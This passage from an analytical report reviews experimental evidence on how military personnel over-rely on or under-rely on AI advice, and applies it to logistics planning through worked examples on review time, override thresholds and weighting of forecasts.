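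Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this shows that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often. After AI advice, those who got no practice answers right changed their answer more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

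About half of the advice was right, though, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The rise and fall with AI knowledge shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to switch. Among people with low practice scores, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

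Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that the general public would do this task much as military personnel would. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by running the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Result | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
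|---|---|---|
| Practice answers right | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Right AI advice "rejected", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures are the closest to the over-reliance rate defined above, and they account for differences in age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The gap of about 10 percentage points is large, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (15.0 to 21.3 for the public, 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets) don't overlap. But it rests on few cases, since cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times. The paper also reports two different sets of figures for how often people changed their answers, with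 the 23 and 14 percent shown here in its summary tables and 11.6 and 6.5 percent in its text. Either way, the cadets switched roughly 40 percent less often.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues conclude from them that both groups reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. But they count people as following advice only if they switched to it, so they seem to count a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI confirm it as rejecting the advice. Their analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions out of nine). If the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost 90 percent of the time. Many of these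 were probably cases where the cadet already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

So the experiment is decent evidence that these cadets over-relied less than comparable civilians, and poor evidence about under-reliance.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training contributes to the difference but say they cannot prove it, and there are many other possible explanations. The cadets were 72 percent male, against 43 percent of the public sample, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They all came from one selective American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which AI tools became far more familiar. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but the adjusted analysis also casts doubt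 on the training explanation. If lessons about AI protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have made fewer of these errors, but AI background made no significant difference.

Trust doesn't explain the gap either. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the public, yet the two groups relied on the advice quite differently. This is a good reason not to use a trust questionnaire to measure reliance.

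The cadets did respond to what the researchers told them about testing. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when told testing was still going on. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding only to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. A vendor can also give planners reassuring descriptions of testing.

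### Approving a strike

Officers may behave differently when more is at stake than a survey answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to a real decision. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was expected to cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

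In a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and calls this a single study with clear limitations.

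This project compares two sources of advice, whereas the comparison at West Point was between advice and the truth. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's key question as whether decision-makers would defer more to AI-generated intelligence than to human analysis. But an officer who approved everything from both sources without reading it would show no bias on this measure, even though her over-reliance rate would be 100 percent. Lower approval for the AI's targets isn't necessarily a mistake either. It is aversion only if the AI's information was at least as good as the human officers', and where civilians are likely to die, hesitating over a system one doesn't understand may be right.

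The result also seems to conflict with press reports from Gaza, in which unnamed sources said they checked AI-generated targets mostly by confirming that the target was a man. Fortune (2024) could not verify those accounts, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. Even if the accounts are accurate, they needn't contradict the experiment, because people who privately distrust the system may still approve its output hastily if a commander orders them to accept it or sets a low standard of proof. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standing procedures. An experiment on individuals can't detect over-reliance that comes from such orders or procedures.

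Australian trainee officers appeared to ignore decision-support software in one experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them 12 short films each of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Participants played the operator of a remote-controlled gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels naming the objects in view, as image-recognition software would add, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly, but what the stranger was carrying often did.

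The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may be why participants paid so little attention to them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to rely on what they see for themselves. With 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The results don't establish that soldiers disregard AI, and Dobos and colleagues don't claim that they do.

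### Advice about plans

Planning for a whole theatre is very different from identifying an aircraft or a weapon, which takes seconds and relies on information on the screen. There is also much less evidence about how staff treat AI-generated plans. The best recent military example comes from the US Army War College, which educates senior officers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame there in July 2025, played by students on a course for army headquarters staff. One team had access to Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on the language model GPT-4o.

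The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI, but the players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. Its plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised they couldn't carry it out. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that this deference delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

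Forgetting a constraint is a common fault in logistics planning, so the episode is relevant. But it rests on one remark by one player, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. They don't report how often teams without AI overlooked their resources, a mistake human staffs have long made. It is mildly encouraging that the players found the flaw, but this took them half an hour of play, and in a real operation the first convoys might have left by then.

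An exercise earlier that month produced a different kind of failure. Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals left out Taiwan, and Donovan never suggested that they consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way language models reason, which they say prevents inferences about situations without precedent. The exercise can't establish that, because Taiwan appeared in neither the scenario nor the students' papers, so nothing prompted Donovan to mention it. But the exercise does show what an omission error looks like in practice. The students had no recommendation about Taiwan to accept or reject, and a record of their agreement with the software would not show the omission.

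Civil aviation researchers were studying over-reliance on planning software more than 30 years ago. Planning a flight around bad weather resembles rerouting supplies because in both, the planner has to weigh fuel, time and risk using forecasts that may be wrong. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) start from the problem that a planning program's model of the world is often incomplete, so the program may fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate. The researchers call this brittleness. The usual safeguard is to let a person make the final decision.

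The team tested that safeguard by trying three designs of a graphical planning tool on 30 pilots. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a companion report, repeats the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. When the computer suggested a route early, it could affect how a person assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. This is worse than accepting a bad route, because if the software has already influenced what a reviewer thinks the problem is, her approval isn't an independent check, however carefully she thinks about it.

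### Why the findings seem to conflict

The cadets mostly stuck to their own answers, the Israeli personnel preferred human sources, the Australians appeared to ignore the labels, and a War College student trusted the machine over their own team's arithmetic. The studies differ too much to average, so together they don't show that military personnel get the balance about right.

The biggest difference may be whether people had formed their own view before the advice arrived. The cadets had to answer before seeing the advice, and the Australian trainees could see the stranger and what he or she was carrying. The wargame players relied on Donovan for their initial plan and then worked from it. The flight-planning experiments also fit this pattern. People seem to defend a judgement they have already made, but build on a recommendation if they get it first. If so, experiments that measure reliance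 by asking for an answer first probably also reduce it. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of the military studies tested it by varying the order of advice and answer.

Stakes also matter. Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI where civilians were most at risk. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets did not have to picture the consequences, and they treated AI and human advisers almost alike. The two studies also differ in nationality, experience and software design, so the difference in results can't be attributed to stakes alone.

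Experience seems to affect reliance on AI in more than one way. People who are good at the task need less help, and in the nine-country study those with better practice scores switched less. People with a moderate amount of AI experience switched most. Experience with the particular system may matter more than either task skill or general AI experience, but participants couldn't gain that in a 12-minute survey.

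The advice in the aircraft experiments was right about half the time, which made it worthless for choosing between two answers, and the ideal participant would have ignored it. Real software has to be far more accurate than that before anyone will buy it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A planner whose software has been right for six months has little reason to check it on the day it goes wrong, so the cadets' low error rate may not last after six months with a good system.

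The form of the question also determines which error a study can find. Kahn and colleagues asked whether people change an answer, so someone who is confident and right can look averse to advice. *Black Box Warfare* compared approval of two sources, which shows which one people prefer but little about whether they catch mistakes. The Australian experiment scored the final decision, which is what a commander cares about most, but doesn't show how anyone reached it. None of the three studies could detect people failing to act because the software had raised no alarm.

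### From targets to supplies

None of these studies measured how military logisticians respond to a recommended allocation of supplies. The airline dispatchers had the most similar occupation, and the War College team had the most similar task. Applying the results of the targeting experiments to logistics therefore requires inference, and some of those results apply better than others.

*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that machine learning makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile is almost purely prediction, because there is a fact to get right. Deciding whether an artillery battalion should get 700 shells or 900 when two others are also short takes a prediction of how many each will fire. It also takes a judgement about whose need matters most, which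 no fact can settle. The aircraft experiments may therefore be some guide to how planners treat an AI's forecasts, but they have little bearing on how planners treat its priorities.

Algorithm aversion is also hard to identify when a decision has no single right answer. In the three-site example, suppose a planner changed the software's 80/40 split between A and B to 60/60. This would add 12 container-days to the expected total, and a researcher who scored her on that number would record algorithm aversion. But if her commander cares about the worst case, she has improved the decision, because her plan takes 780 container-days for a war in the south and the software's takes 840.

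Planners can also follow part of a recommendation. Researchers who study advice often measure this by how far people move from their own first figure towards the adviser's. If a planner would have sent 1,000 shells, the software proposes 700 and she settles on 900, she has moved 100 of the 300 shells between the two figures, so she gave the advice a weight of one third. The measure is useful for quantities because a simple yes or no wouldn't record how far she moved. However, she has to write down her own figure before she sees the software's, and the measure doesn't show whether one third was the right weight.

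Some parts of an allocation have right answers, such as how many free slots a site has or whether a road can carry the convoy. An exercise can measure over-reliance on AI advice about these parts much as the aircraft experiments did, by planting known faults and counting how many the staff miss. This method doesn't cover disputes about priorities, but it does cover the fault that caught out the War College team.

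Poor feedback is a bigger obstacle. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned immediately during practice whether they were right. A planner who places stock in a depot may wait years to find out, or never find out if no war comes. Even a war is an unreliable test, since a sound plan can still turn out badly. Planners therefore have few chances to learn how good the software is, and must judge it by its reputation, the vendor's claims and how polished the plan looks. This makes the cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" more worrying for logistics than it was in the aircraft experiments, where the cadets could at least look at the wings.

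AI advice on large supply plans is also harder to check. Kahn and colleagues analysed errors only in the easier rounds because participants couldn't verify the advice by eye in the harder ones. Most large supply plans resemble the harder rounds. In the nine-country study, people switched about 3 percentage points more often when the task was harder. The effect is small, but it suggests that people rely more on advice they can't check.

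Planners are probably more willing to follow AI advice on routine supply because the stakes seem lower. The Israeli participants held back over the estimated civilian harm from a proposed strike. A fuel schedule normally includes no casualty estimate, although a unit that runs out of fuel under fire may lose people. Planners may therefore feel little reluctance to follow advice about pallets, but more about blood or evacuation flights. This is a guess from one study of a different task.

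Over-reliance looks like the larger risk when a planner receives a complicated plan before forming her own view and has no quick way to check it. Under-reliance looks more likely when she has direct knowledge that competes with the software's, or when the harm from a mistake is obvious. An inexpensive experiment could test the first claim. Researchers could give logistics planners a series of allocation problems with recommended plans, some sound and some that send 80 containers to a depot with 60 free slots. Half of the planners would draft their own allocation before seeing the software's. If the timing of advice matters as much as the wargame and flight-planning studies suggest, those planners should catch more of the overfilled depots.

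## What a short deadline does to human review

A planner needs time to draft her own allocation before she sees the software's, and a deadline often leaves her too little. Suppose the artillery battalion's convoy leaves in 20 minutes and the software proposes 700 shells. To check that figure, the planner has to confirm the stock, look at the firing forecast, ask about the road and find out what the other two battalions are about to do. If she has time for only one of these checks, she will probably pick the quickest, which may not be the one most likely to reveal an error.

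The AI's recommended figure also influences the planner's final figure. People tend to start from the first figure they see and adjust it as they think, which psychologists call anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier research in which people under time pressure used less of the available information and stopped adjusting sooner. Suppose the AI recommends 700 shells and each of the planner's four checks would lead her to add 50, so that a full review would end at 900. With time for only one check, she stops at 750. The log records an override, even though she has made only a quarter of the correction.

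If the planner doesn't finish her review in time, the convoy waits if the commander has to sign the order, but if orders go out unless somebody objects, the AI's recommendation takes effect as if she had approved it.

### One urgent decision or hundreds of routine ones

Planners can be short of time because a single decision is urgent or because there are too many decisions. Three planners on a 12-hour shift have 2,160 minutes between them. If the software makes 600 recommendations in that shift, they have an average of 3.6 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, three planners working without breaks or other duties can check 180 recommendations, or 30 percent, and checking all 600 would take ten planners.

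They could instead give every recommendation its 3.6 minutes. Suppose 30 of the 600 are wrong and a proper check finds 80 percent of the errors it covers. Checking 180 at random would then catch about seven errors. A quick look at all 600 does better only if it finds more than 24 percent of the errors. It might manage that for a misplaced decimal point, but not for a fault that takes a phone call to a depot to discover. (Planners can also improve on a random choice by checking the riskiest recommendations.)

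More staff would solve this problem, but they may not help with a single convoy that leaves in 20 minutes. If the depot takes half an hour to answer, extra planners won't get the answer any sooner. The planner needs to start earlier, delay the departure or send something she can still recall.

Faster software gives reviewers more decisions to make. A program that revises 100 allocations six times a shift produces 600 recommendations, each of which takes as long to check as before. Stable plans therefore reduce review time as well as disruption. In the Coast Guard case, the first revised schedule had 52 major changes and the second had 11. At 12 minutes a change, a reviewer would need more than ten hours for the first schedule and just over two for the second.

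### Experiments with a clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked people recruited online to solve puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but second-best one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when the time ran out, but participants could carry on.

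| | Accuracy, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| AI's answer shown first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Over-reliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, though a second-best medicine still earned half a point for accuracy. When the AI's answer came first, timers raised over-reliance from 41 to 59 percent but barely reduced accuracy. People without the AI did much worse under the timers, so the AI helped most when people were rushed.

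Accuracy fell only slightly with timers, but mistakes per hour rose more sharply because people also worked faster. At these speeds, someone who saw the AI's answer first would finish about 47 puzzles an hour without timers and follow about 8 poor recommendations. With timers, she would finish about 88 and follow about 21. A headquarters that handles more deliveries this way gets more good ones and more bad ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a bad one.

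In the other experiment, the same 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer every five minutes, and over-reliance did not rise significantly under the timer. One reason may be that people who had worked against the clock kept the same pace after the timer was gone. A staff that has rushed for weeks might likewise keep skimming in quiet periods.

In luggage screening, it also mattered whether advice came before or after a person's own inspection. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) discusses work by Rieger and Manzey, who gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When the software's advice came first, people did worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had the software. When the advice came after their own inspection, only those working without the software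 did worse under the shorter limit. In both set-ups, people using the software mostly did worse than the software would have done alone.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to give their own answer and how long they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. Shortening the first period had different effects in different tasks. People with less time for the final decision were less likely to follow the AI and more often kept their own answer.

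Hurry may therefore make people more likely to stick with whichever answer came first, the software's or their own. This doesn't fully explain the alien experiment, where over-reliance also rose a little when people had answered first. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, cites studies in which people followed advice less blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. Both this finding and Cao and colleagues' result could hold if extra time helps people accept more good advice and less bad advice.

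The experiment closest to logistics is in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), where Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject software's choice of uninhabited vehicle for a mission. With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and, according to Salatino and colleagues, caught fewer of the software's errors. Showing more of the software's reasoning helped overall but did not cancel the effect of the shorter limit, because people also need time to read an explanation.

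In an earlier experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often when time was short. Their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so people who rely on automation more often under time pressure don't necessarily check its output less.

Newer results are mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the average weight pathology participants gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. This modest increase doesn't show whether the extra advice they followed was right. Salatino and colleagues tested 36 Belgian cadets and officers, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a drone strike. The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance and change the decisions, but they report no such effect on how often participants attacked. Participants felt less responsible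 when they had AI advice (69 against 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 against 73). These small differences in how people felt don't show that anyone checked less carefully.

A deadline can improve results if it stops people from overriding good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore highly reliable automation and did worse than the automation would have done alone. Under time pressure they complied, and did as well as the automation or better. If a deadline forced the invented planners who reviewed 200 recommendations to accept them all, Adams's decisions would be right 90 percent of the time instead of 89, but Baker's would fall from 99 percent to 90. So a deadline does the most damage where the reviewers are good, and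 an armed force that has never measured its reviewers' accuracy can't tell how much a deadline reduces it.

Most of the tasks in these experiments lasted seconds, and everything people needed was on the screen. A logistics planner may have an hour but need information from someone at a depot who isn't answering. The experiments are good evidence that hurry can weaken review, but we can't reliably estimate from them how much it would weaken review in a headquarters.

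### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force compared people with planning software in a series of experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. For the first, it claimed a seven-fold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Maj. Gen. Robert Claude as saying that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. (Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times more options from the machines, so the two figures must count different things.)

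Claude also said that not all of the software's plans would work. He gave no error rate, but described subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A reviewer can't spot that at a glance. Reading ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. The software saves time only if the planners look at fewer plans, check each one faster, or accept some unchecked.

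The third experiment did measure errors. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, quotes the project's leader, Col. John Ohlund, as saying that the best software produced plans up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that the plans were 97 percent "viable" and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

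The gap is weaker evidence about ordinary planning than it seems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports Ohlund's caveats. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to read beforehand. The company with the best result had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. A headquarters in a crisis may have nobody free to do that. The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing candidate plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

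The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The third experiment therefore can't show that the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude had described. That mistake would matter at least as much for an airlift as for a strike.

Neither account gives a figure for how often operators chose a bad plan from the software's list. Reviewers would find it hard to improve on a tool that is right 97 percent of the time. But a participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as only "about 80% solutions", though she said they were a good foundation and increased her trust. Such outputs save time if the planner finds and fixes the remaining problems, but a rushed planner may stop too soon.

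### Faster airlift planning and wartime tools

Planning without such software is slow and has its own faults. In 2025 a team on Guam needed nearly 24 hours to send ten tankers to refuel six transport aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling*, Wilkins, Smith and colleagues (2008) found that the Air Force's flight managers were overburdened with monitoring and fixed problems one mission at a time, often at the expense of other missions. Their prototype was meant to help with this. Software that checks the whole schedule can catch a conflict that a busy person would miss, so slower human planning isn't automatically safer.

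Air Mobility Command has since tried a planning program called ARTIV. Retired Gen. Paul Selva, whose company makes it, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* that it does in five to ten minutes what can take hours or days. His claim is about speed, not the quality of the plans.

NITMRE, the command's chat and search project, speeds up an earlier step by helping staff find the people and information they need to change a flight. It doesn't choose the new schedule. In the 2025 Pacific exercise, Lt. Col. James Vanderneck, who ran the C-130 transport detachment, praised the software for putting the right people in one conversation. He said that if weather closed Wake Island, controllers could use it to find every inbound flight and tell the crews to turn back before they burned most of their fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the gains he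 described and one error, the mistaken alert to a crew, but gives no error rate.

MIT News' *Artificial intelligence enhances air mobility planning* describes AI summaries that can flag problems, such as crew members missing visas for Congo, and link back to the original messages. A planner can use the links to confirm a warning in seconds. But they don't help her find problems the summary left out, and with hundreds of messages a day she is unlikely to read the rest.

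The same difficulty affects Transcom's daily summary tool, which its staff built during the 2026 Iran war. Ryan Samuelson, the command's data chief, told Vincent that Gen. Reed could ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours, including how many movements were late, and get an answer in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing the same summary. Samuelson's comparison covers time and labour but not how often the tool's summary is wrong. If the old team had kept preparing its version for a week, Transcom could have counted the differences between the two.

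Samuelson also told his staff to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, then collect feedback and improve it. The developers sat beside the people using their tools, so they could hear about obvious faults almost immediately, but not about a missing flight that nobody noticed. After the second DASH experiment, Claude said that a two-week sprint had left too little time to build in all the checks, and Transcom's developers had one day to produce a first version. In a war, a rough tool may be better than none, especially if it writes summaries that staff can compare with other reports, but the case is weaker for a tool that recommends which unit gets less than it needs.

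### Is a last-minute override worth having?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a Modern War Institute article mainly about targeting that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to correct a military AI system. A person under fire is tired, stressed and short of time, and often knows no more than the system does. If she relies on cues that follow a pattern, designers can build them into the model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect one person in a hurry to do better.

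Santoro wants commanders to decide beforehand how much risk of each kind of error they will accept, and to build that decision into the system. People would still monitor the system in use, but they would look for signs that it was failing as a whole rather than second-guess each decision. The capacity calculation supports him on this point, since three planners can't properly review 600 recommendations even if a rule requires them to approve every one.

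His argument is weaker when the planner has information that the software lacks, which is common in logistics because stock records lag and access can change in an afternoon. A planner who has just heard that a bridge is down doesn't need to out-think the optimiser to correct it. She can also reject a bad plan without having a better one. In an unfamiliar situation, she may not know where the shells should go but still recognise that the software's plan uses a road that no longer exists.

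Limits agreed beforehand can also give planners more time for the decisions that need it. Suppose the commander lets the software make any transfer of up to 100 shells that leaves every unit with at least two days' supply and that staff can reverse by the next morning. If 420 of the 600 recommendations meet those conditions, the planners can give the other 180 a full 12 minutes each. The commander also needs to limit the total, because ten transfers of 90 shells would each fall within the 100-shell limit but would move 900 shells altogether. And if the stock records are wrong, the software may count a unit as having two days' supply when it has none.

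For a larger and more urgent decision, planners can sometimes begin with the part they are unlikely to regret. Suppose the software recommends sending 700 of the 1,500 shells to the first battalion and 400 to each of the other two. The staff disagree about priorities, but every split they would consider gives the first battalion at least 500 and the others at least 300 each. They can send those 1,100 shells now and spend the next hour deciding about the remaining 400. Ohlund similarly argues for having software generate many plans, since a force can explore several and keep its options open.

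Waiting also carries risks. Holding back part of a shipment means sending a second convoy, which needs drivers and an escort and exposes them to attack on the same road. The first battalion could also run out of shells during the delay. Some moves, such as sending the only available ship to one of two ports, can't be split at all. The commander should decide before the crisis which moves are worth holding for a proper check and how long the staff may hold them. None of the experiments described here tested such rules, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on the evidence that people review badly in a hurry.

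## When an override improves the plan

A planner who has time to check a recommendation must still decide whether her findings justify changing it. An override improves the plan if she has relevant information that the model lacks and the benefits of acting on it outweigh the drawbacks of the change.

People know a good deal that models leave out. Jason Ryan, who helped build a planning program for aircraft carriers, gave MIT News the example of a deck handler who knows that a pilot due to land has a history of shaky landings. The handler may move him up the order so that he has time for another try if he botches the first. A pilot's reputation is hard to program into a system. A logistics planner may likewise have heard that a port's crane operators are about to strike, or that a host government will refuse a ship carrying ammunition.

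Other overrides rest on no information about the plan. A planner may add a fifth to every order because her unit always has, or refuse to leave a depot half empty because it looks careless. She may also distrust the software because last week's convoy arrived late, which is a good reason only if the cause is still there. She should expect the same delay today if the convoy was routed over a collapsed bridge that is still on the software's map, but if the driver fell ill, the delay is no reason to doubt today's route.

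### Acting on a doubtful report

Suppose the software sends a ship through a port, and a liaison officer then reports that the port has closed. If the report is true, following the plan loses 10 days. If it is false, diverting the ship loses 2. Write p for the chance that the report is true. Following the plan then loses 10p days on average and overriding it loses 2(1 − p), so the planner should override when

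p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2, which means p > 1/6.

She should therefore divert the ship if she thinks the report has more than a one-in-six chance of being true, even if she thinks it is probably false. In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless override divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly keeping the plan.

The chance that a reported closure is real depends on how often ports close and how good the source is. Suppose this port closes on 20 days in every 1,000. The officer's contacts report 18 of those closures, but they also raise a false alarm on 49 of the 980 days when the port is open. So 18 of their 67 reports, or 27 percent, are true. That is above the one-sixth threshold, so the planner should divert the ship every time. Diverting on all 67 reports loses 98 days through false alarms, while ignoring them all loses 180 days. Nearly three quarters of her overrides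 will turn out to have been unnecessary, and a superior who counted only those would tell her to stop.

The loss from a needless override has to include everything the change disturbs. If diverting the ship also delays another unit's cargo by a day, whether or not the port is closed, the threshold rises from one sixth to one quarter. The threshold also rises with time, so a report that justifies an override on Monday may not justify one on Thursday. Once the ship has passed the turning to the other port, a needless diversion might lose 6 days instead of 2, and the planner would then need the chance of a closed port to be above 37.5 percent.

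Some days of delay also matter more than others, and software cannot determine how much more. If a ten-day delay would leave a brigade without fuel, and its commander considers that as bad as 40 ordinary days of delay, the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

The planner may also be able to check the report. At 27 percent, her better choice is to divert, which loses about 1.5 days on average. A call that settled the question would remove that loss, so it is worth holding the ship for up to that long to get an answer. Checking is most valuable near the threshold, where the decision is closest. If she were already 90 percent sure of the closure, a call would save only 0.2 days on average, and she should divert first and phone afterwards.

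### How much weight the planner's figure deserves

Many overrides change a quantity instead of replacing one route with another. Suppose the software and the planner each estimate how many truckloads of fuel a division will need tomorrow. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The software's typical error (its standard deviation) is 10 truckloads and the planner's is 20, and the errors are independent. If the planner's figure gets a weight w and the software's gets the rest, the squared error of the combination averages

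(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 20².

The combined forecast's typical error is smallest when the planner's figure has a weight of w = 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2. The sum is then 64 + 16 = 80, and its square root gives a typical error of about 8.9 truckloads. If the software forecasts 100 truckloads and the planner forecasts 130, the best estimate is 106. Her errors are typically twice as large as the software's, but including her figure still reduces the typical error by about 11 percent, from 10 truckloads to 8.9. Equal weights would give a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than using the software alone.

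Averaging the two estimates helps less if they rest on the same data. If both start from a week-old stock report, both will miss the same 20 truckloads, and averaging cannot remove that error. Statisticians measure how closely the errors are related with a correlation, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight for the planner | Typical error at that weight | Typical error if she keeps a weight of 0.2 |
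|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the planner's figure adds nothing to the software's, and giving it the old weight makes the forecast worse.

People tend to overlook the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model what happens when a person treats an AI's advice as independent of what she already knows, although both draw on some of the same evidence. The benefit of the advice is whatever it adds to her knowledge, minus the harm from counting the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is small, the advice helps. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI leaves her worse off than no advice, and only a much better AI makes up for the double counting. When it is large, either she or the AI should decide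 alone, depending on which is better. These results come from a mathematical model, although Amin and colleagues base its central assumption on experiments in which people neglected such correlations. A forecast that agrees with a planner's own should therefore reassure her only if the two come from different sources.

A weight of 0.2 is also right only on average. Suppose the software forecasts that the artillery battalion will fire 450 shells tomorrow, but the planner has just learned that a ceasefire begins at midnight and expects 50. If she gives her own figure the usual 0.2, she ends up with 370 shells, far more than the battalion will need. The next week the software forecasts 450 again, and she has only a feeling that the number should be 550. Using the same weight, she raises the forecast to 470 for no good reason.

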